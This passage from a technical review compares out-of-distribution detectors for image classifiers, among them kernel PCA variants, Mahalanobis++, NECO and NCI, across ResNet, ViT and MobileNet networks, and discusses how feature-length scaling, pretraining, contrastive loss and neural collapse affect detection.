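| Mahalanobis++ | not reported | 40.28 / 91.28 |
| ViM | 61.81 / 85.83 | 38.83 / 89.85 |
| Energy | 58.41 / 86.17 | 40.97 / 87.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.97 / 85.01 | 56.75 / 86.65 |
| CoRP | 48.60 / 87.53 | 51.25 / 87.34 |
| Nyström, low-energy | 38.15 / 91.02 | 41.92 / 88.92 |
| CoRP and Nyström combined | not reported | 32.20 / 88.59 |

The order of the detectors reverses on the ViT because the Mahalanobis distance improves, while CoRP does about equally well on both networks. The Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 44 points lower on the ViT and overtakes CoRP in both metrics. The Nyström version is slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance in FPR95 and slightly worse in AUROC, although it uses class scores to choose its landmarks. The energy score has a lower FPR95 than either kernel version.

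CoRP leads nearest neighbours by 5.4 points on ResNet-50 and 5.5 on the ViT. So the kernel keeps its lead over a detector that also uses unit-length features and distances, but loses it to detectors that use class means and covariances or class scores.

Combining CoRP with the Nyström version gives the lowest FPR95 in the comparison, and Fang and colleagues describe this as a new state of the art. The AUROC doesn't support that description, because at 88.59% it is below that of the Nyström version alone and well below the 91.31% of NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour detector that also uses the energy score. Most of the disagreement between the two metrics comes from Textures, where the combination has an AUROC of 78.1%, although its two parts reach 89.2% and 87.0% separately. On the other three sets, the combination improves both metrics. An operator who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs might still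 prefer it, but shouldn't expect it to rank inputs better overall.

Fang and colleagues report neither plain PCA nor CoP on this network, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to scaling and how much is due to the Gaussian kernel. The labelled probes give little reason to expect a large contribution from the kernel. On the ViT-B/16 that Long and colleagues tested, a linear probe had an AUROC above 96% on seven of eight datasets.

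### MobileNet and the earlier blocks of ResNet-50

For MobileNet, Fang and colleagues report kernel PCA results only after multiplying them by another score, S. The table shows average FPR95 in per cent.

| Score S | S alone | With norm-divided PCA | With CoP | With CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.51 | 68.93 | 66.72 | 65.36 |
| Energy | 62.39 | 55.11 | 50.72 | 44.70 |
| BATS | 52.91 | 48.90 | 44.29 | 38.30 |
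| ReAct | 48.91 | 36.75 | 39.30 | 34.66 |

The results resemble those on ResNet-50. CoRP is best in every row, and its lead over norm-divided PCA is again smallest with ReAct, at 2 points. That lead comes from Textures and iNaturalist, while norm-divided PCA is slightly better on both scene datasets. Replacing CoRP with the Nyström version lowers FPR95 with ReAct to 26.42%, but again uses more information from the class scores.

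These numbers show that the fused detectors work on a second convolutional network, but not whether PCA fails on MobileNet for the same reason as on ResNet-50. The reasons may differ, because the Mahalanobis detector behaves differently on the two networks. Its FPR95 on SUN is 98.5% with ResNet-50 and 47.8% with MobileNet, while on Textures it is 55.8% with ResNet-50 and 92.4% with MobileNet.

Comparing layers within one network is cleaner, since the architecture, weights and images stay the same. Fang and colleagues ran both kernel versions on the output of each of the four block groups in ResNet-50.

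| Position | CoRP, FPR95 / AUROC | Nyström, FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80.87 / 67.42 | 80.48 / 67.86 |
| Group 2 | 79.69 / 67.52 | 79.96 / 68.26 |
| Group 3 | 72.38 / 74.72 | 61.59 / 80.53 |
| Group 4 (z) | 48.60 / 87.53 | 38.15 / 91.02 |

Almost all the improvement comes in the last two groups. Fang and colleagues attribute it to the higher-level meaning that deep layers capture. Since later layers can't add information about the image, they must make an existing difference easier for this detector to use. A probe trained with labels at each position would show whether later layers also make in-distribution and out-of-distribution features more linearly separable.

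### Feature length across 44 networks

Müller and Hein provide the most extensive evidence on how detector performance varies between networks. They tested the Mahalanobis distance with and without scaling on 44 ImageNet networks, using NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-hard, OpenImage-O and Textures as OOD sets. They wanted to know why the distance works very well on some networks and badly on others with similar accuracy.

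If features were normally distributed, as the Mahalanobis distance assumes, the feature vectors of a class would have nearly equal lengths. For example, if 1,024 independent features had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the vector's length would be about 32 and would typically vary by only 2%. Müller and Hein observed far more variation in length, both within and between classes, in SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features that compares patches within local windows.

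This variation affected the detector because images with short feature vectors received small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. The detector therefore accepted many OOD images with short vectors as ID. To check that length was responsible, Müller and Hein rescaled the OOD features and found that lengthening them made detection easier, while shortening them made it harder. PCA on ResNet-50 fails partly for the same reason, so the problem isn't confined to one architecture or one detector.

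Scaling SwinV2-B's features to unit length lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also brought the variances of individual classes closer to the shared covariance, reducing a measure of the difference from 0.26 to 0.12. The measure was already 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation. Scaling didn't change the measure for that network, and it raised the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%.

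Scaling lowered the average FPR95 over all 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped on 41 of them. The exceptions were two ViTs trained with augreg and an ordinary ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Fang and colleagues list 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance on their ResNet-50. Their OOD sets differ, and the version they describe combines several layers, but the gap also suggests that results from one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

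Nearest neighbours also uses unit-length features and can fit a boundary of almost any shape, but it averaged 48.9%, 14 points worse than Mahalanobis++. On these networks, using the class means and the spread of the features helped more than a flexible boundary. Müller and Hein did not include kernel PCA, so its rank on most of the 44 networks is unknown.

Their results also allow several comparisons in which the architecture stays fixed. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent.

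| Architecture | What differs | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, convolutional | without → with ImageNet-21K | 46.3 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with augreg | without → with ImageNet-21K | 49.6 → 25.7 | 48.0 → 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K | four training recipes | 25.7 to 54.2 | 27.5 to 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary → contrastive loss | 49.5 → 95.5 | 52.0 → 44.5 |

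Pretraining data matters a great deal. The 44 networks include ten pairs with the same architecture, size and broad training method, but only one network in each pair was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That network had the lower Mahalanobis++ FPR95 in all ten pairs, by 4 to 20 points. The paired networks may differ in smaller ways, such as image size, and some of the advantage could come from pretraining on classes that resemble the OOD images.

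The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Four ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on the same dataset differ by up to 28.5 points in Mahalanobis FPR95. Scaling the features to unit length reduces this spread to 10.7 points, so much of the difference seems to come from how the recipes affect feature length.

Architecture alone is a poor predictor of how well Mahalanobis++ performs. Without ImageNet-21K pretraining, its FPR95 varies among both convolutional networks (37.5% on ConvNeXtV2-B and 52.0% on ResNet-50) and transformers (40.1% on SwinV2-B and 48.0% on ViT-B/16). The Mahalanobis distance therefore more likely performs well on Fang and colleagues' ViT because of the model's pretraining and training recipe than because of its transformer design.

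Vision-language pretraining, in which a network learns to match images with captions, doesn't remove the length problem. On a ViT-B/16 that began as the vision-language model CLIP, scaling lowered FPR95 from 43.2% to 28.1%. The unscaled distance also accepted more than 10% of the images in 14 of 17 tests made of artificial noise and similarly simple pictures; after scaling, it did so in none of them. On a network derived from SigLIP, a later vision-language model, scaling lowered FPR95 from 28.8% to 24.5%. Both networks were trained on ImageNet classes after pretraining, so the results don't apply to vision-language features before that step.

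### How much length to remove

Scaling to unit length removes all differences in length, which is more than some networks need. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, turned the correction into a dial:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β), and the direction of each vector stays the same. For example, if two vectors have lengths 10 and 20, β = 0 leaves them unchanged, with a length ratio of 2. The ratio falls to 1.41 at β = 0.5 and grows to 4 at β = −1. At β = 1, both vectors have length 1.

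Janiak and colleagues tried values between −2 and 2 and found that the best one varied widely with the network and the OOD set. Sometimes it was negative, which means that exaggerating the differences in length helped. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that differences in length between ID and OOD features are harmful, although they were harmful on the networks that Fang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues examined.

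Janiak and colleagues choose β without OOD data by combining two measurements of ID features. The local intrinsic dimensionality, m, estimates the number of directions in which a point's neighbours spread out. The slope s describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Several versions of the Mahalanobis distance detected OOD inputs better in networks with a smaller product m|s|.

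The selection rule is less straightforward than this correlation suggests. It computes m|s| for each β and picks the most pronounced turning point in the tested range, which is a maximum for some networks and a minimum for others. Janiak and colleagues note that the trend between networks need not hold when β changes within one network. The rule is therefore justified mainly by its results, and the gain is small. Average FPR95 over 12 transformers was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the selected β. The selected β beat both fixed choices on seven of the 12, by at most 1.4 points.

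Their analysis of separate directions is more informative about the subspace claim. They ordered the directions by ID variance and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the widest or only the narrowest. A few wide directions were enough on some networks, while most directions were necessary on others. On a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the narrow directions gave the best FPR95. PCA reconstruction error also relies on narrow directions, so it should suit networks like this ViT but miss most of the signal where OOD inputs differ along wide directions.

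A large average difference between ID and OOD features isn't enough for good detection. BEiTv2, a transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, showed larger differences between ID and OOD in many directions when fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K than on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 was no better. The detector adds up all directions, so variation among ID images can hide a clear difference between the averages.

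### Supervised contrastive training

Changing the loss tests the kernel more directly, because Fang and colleagues report results for both CoP and CoRP in this case. Supervised contrastive training compares images by the angle between their vectors. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, and the last column shows the gain from adding the Gaussian kernel to unit-length features.

| ID data and network | Loss | CoP | CoRP | Gain |
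|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 58.40 | 48.60 | 9.80 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | contrastive | 35.47 | 32.11 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 37.78 | 27.34 | 10.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | contrastive | 10.06 | 7.35 | 2.71 |

On ImageNet-1K, changing the loss lowers CoP's FPR95 by 23 points, more than twice the reduction from adding the Gaussian kernel under the ordinary loss. The kernel improves AUROC by 3.7 points under the ordinary loss but only 0.6 under the new one. One explanation is that training by angle already puts ID features into compact groups that a flat subspace of the scaled features can describe.

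The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks that contrastive features have less curvature for a kernel to exploit, because fewer errors remain to be corrected. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel removes about 27% of CoP's false acceptances under either loss. On ImageNet-1K, the share falls from 17% to 9% with the contrastive loss. Only the ImageNet-1K result suggests less curvature, and it comes from one pair of networks.

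The importance of scaling doesn't shrink in the same way. On the contrastive ResNet-50 tested by Müller and Hein, scaling lowered the FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis distance from 95.5% to 44.5%. Sun and colleagues found an equally large effect for nearest neighbours. A loss based on angles doesn't constrain the length of z, so the length may vary in ways unrelated to familiarity.

Fang and colleagues write that CoP and CoRP beat the other baselines on each OOD set after contrastive training, but in their results the energy score has a lower FPR95 than both on iNaturalist and Places. The longer paper adds the Nyström version, which lowers the average FPR95 on ImageNet further, to 20.09%. The improvement again comes from plants and scenes, while Textures gets worse, with an FPR95 of 24.5% against 10.2% for CoRP. On CIFAR-10, the Nyström version is no better than CoRP.

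### Where neural collapse puts unfamiliar inputs

Neural collapse may offer a general answer, since many architectures approach it. The features of each class shrink to their mean, and the C class means spread out evenly around the overall mean, so the cosine between any two centered class means approaches −1/(C − 1). Papyan and colleagues also describe how the last layer's weight vectors align with the class means and the network comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

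With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the means form an equilateral triangle. If z has three numbers, all ID features end up at the corners of this triangle, in one plane. PCA fits the plane perfectly. Whether it detects an OOD input depends on where that input lands:

- **Off the plane.** The reconstruction error is positive, so PCA detects it.
- **At the centre of the triangle.** The reconstruction error is 0, but the input is far from every class mean, so distance to the nearest mean detects it.
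- **At a corner.** The input has the same features as a familiar class, and no detector on z can reject it.

The centre lies inside the triangle, so no hyperplane can put it on one side and all three classes on the other. A linear score can place at most two classes above the centre, which limits the AUROC to 67%. Collapse can therefore make features linearly inseparable even when they don't overlap. With 1,000 classes, a linear score can place 999 of them above the centre, for an AUROC of up to 99.9%. But it places them above by only 1/999 of the length of a class mean, and a small spread within the classes would eliminate that margin.

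Short OOD vectors on ResNet-50 are consistent with OOD inputs landing nearer the centre. But they can't all be at the centre, since a linear probe separates iNaturalist from ImageNet almost perfectly on such a network. Scaling also works poorly for inputs very near the centre, because the direction of a very short centred vector is mostly noise.

Two detectors build on this geometry. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues hypothesised in *NECO* (2023) that collapse influences OOD features as well as ID ones. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the leading principal components of the ID features. This share is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the centred vector and the PCA subspace. Plain PCA's error is the vector's length times sin θ, whereas NECO uses only the angle, much as norm-divided PCA does.

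Ben Ammar and colleagues report that NECO generalises strongly across architectures, but a wider test by Müller and Hein was less favourable. Although NECO is derived from a property that many networks share, its performance depended heavily on the network, with FPR95 ranging from 21.8% on a large transformer, EVA02-L, to 76.6% on ResNet-50. Its average FPR95 of 46.0% was worse than that of the unscaled Mahalanobis distance.

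*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) proposes a detector called NCI. As *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes it, NCI measures how closely the centred feature vector lines up with the weight vector of the predicted class, and adds a term for feature length, which scaling to unit length would discard. In the triangle example, an input off the plane has a feature vector that lines up badly with every weight vector, and an input near the centre has a short feature vector.

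### Networks trained on one kind of image

Collapse is most severe when the training images all look alike. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studies ResNet-50 networks trained on eight such datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food, clothing and rocks. Specialised classifiers are often trained on this kind of data, which standard benchmarks such as ImageNet-1K don't represent.

The study measures collapse by effective rank. Variance spread evenly over k directions gives an effective rank of k, and uneven variance lowers it. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. It was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and about 13 times for household waste. Images within one class of rock or waste vary a lot, so the network can't compress them as far.

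The proposed mechanism resembles Long and colleagues' theory of which information is useful for a classifier to keep. If every training image comes from the same microscope, nothing about the microscope helps predict the class. An image from a quite different source may therefore differ from the training images mainly in directions that training has suppressed. On these networks, FPR95 could be above 50% even for extreme changes of image type.

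Each feature z has a part inside the subspace that separates the classes and a part outside it. If the outside part has an average squared length of at most τ² for both ID and OOD features, ignoring it changes the squared distance between two features by at most 4τ² on average. When τ is small, the outside part therefore has little effect on nearest-neighbour methods. The Mahalanobis distance would normally amplify directions with low variance, but implementations often add a constant λ to every variance for numerical stability, which caps the amplification.

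The groups can still be linearly separable. Suppose that, in one outside direction, ID features have a standard deviation of 0.01 and OOD features have the same spread but are shifted by 0.05. A hyperplane perpendicular to this direction has an AUROC of about 99.98%. But with λ = 0.01, the shift adds only about 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, compared with 25 without λ, and ordinary variation in other directions would easily hide it.

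The measurements suggest that such a difference often survives. On the six most collapsed datasets, OOD features had more energy outside the class subspace than ID features in 28 of 30 train–test splits, so OOD inputs do tend to leave the ID subspace, if only slightly. A labelled linear probe would show how much of this difference a hyperplane can use. The study leaves open whether another scoring rule could recover it.

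Its own remedy is to change the training. The method takes features from DINOv2, a large network trained on varied images without class labels, removes the directions that separate the classes, and trains the network to imitate parts of what remains. On ResNet-50, this lowered FPR95 on images from other domains by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, averaged over the eight datasets. The detectors kept the same form, so the gains came from better features rather than a more flexible boundary.

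DINOv2's self-supervised features, used directly, gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain. The study attributes the second figure to self-supervised features having no structure that separates classes. That goes further than the evidence, because an ID-only detector can miss a difference that a labelled probe would find. Balachandran's experiments with text and scanned documents show the same kind of gap, though they used 77-number signatures rather than penultimate features.

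Out-of-distribution detection can still get worse when a network with rich pretraining is later trained on one kind of image. In networks that started from DINOv2 and were fine-tuned on a single domain, the effective rank fell during training and FPR95 tended to rise. An operator who fine-tunes a general network on specialised images should therefore repeat the separability test on the final weights.
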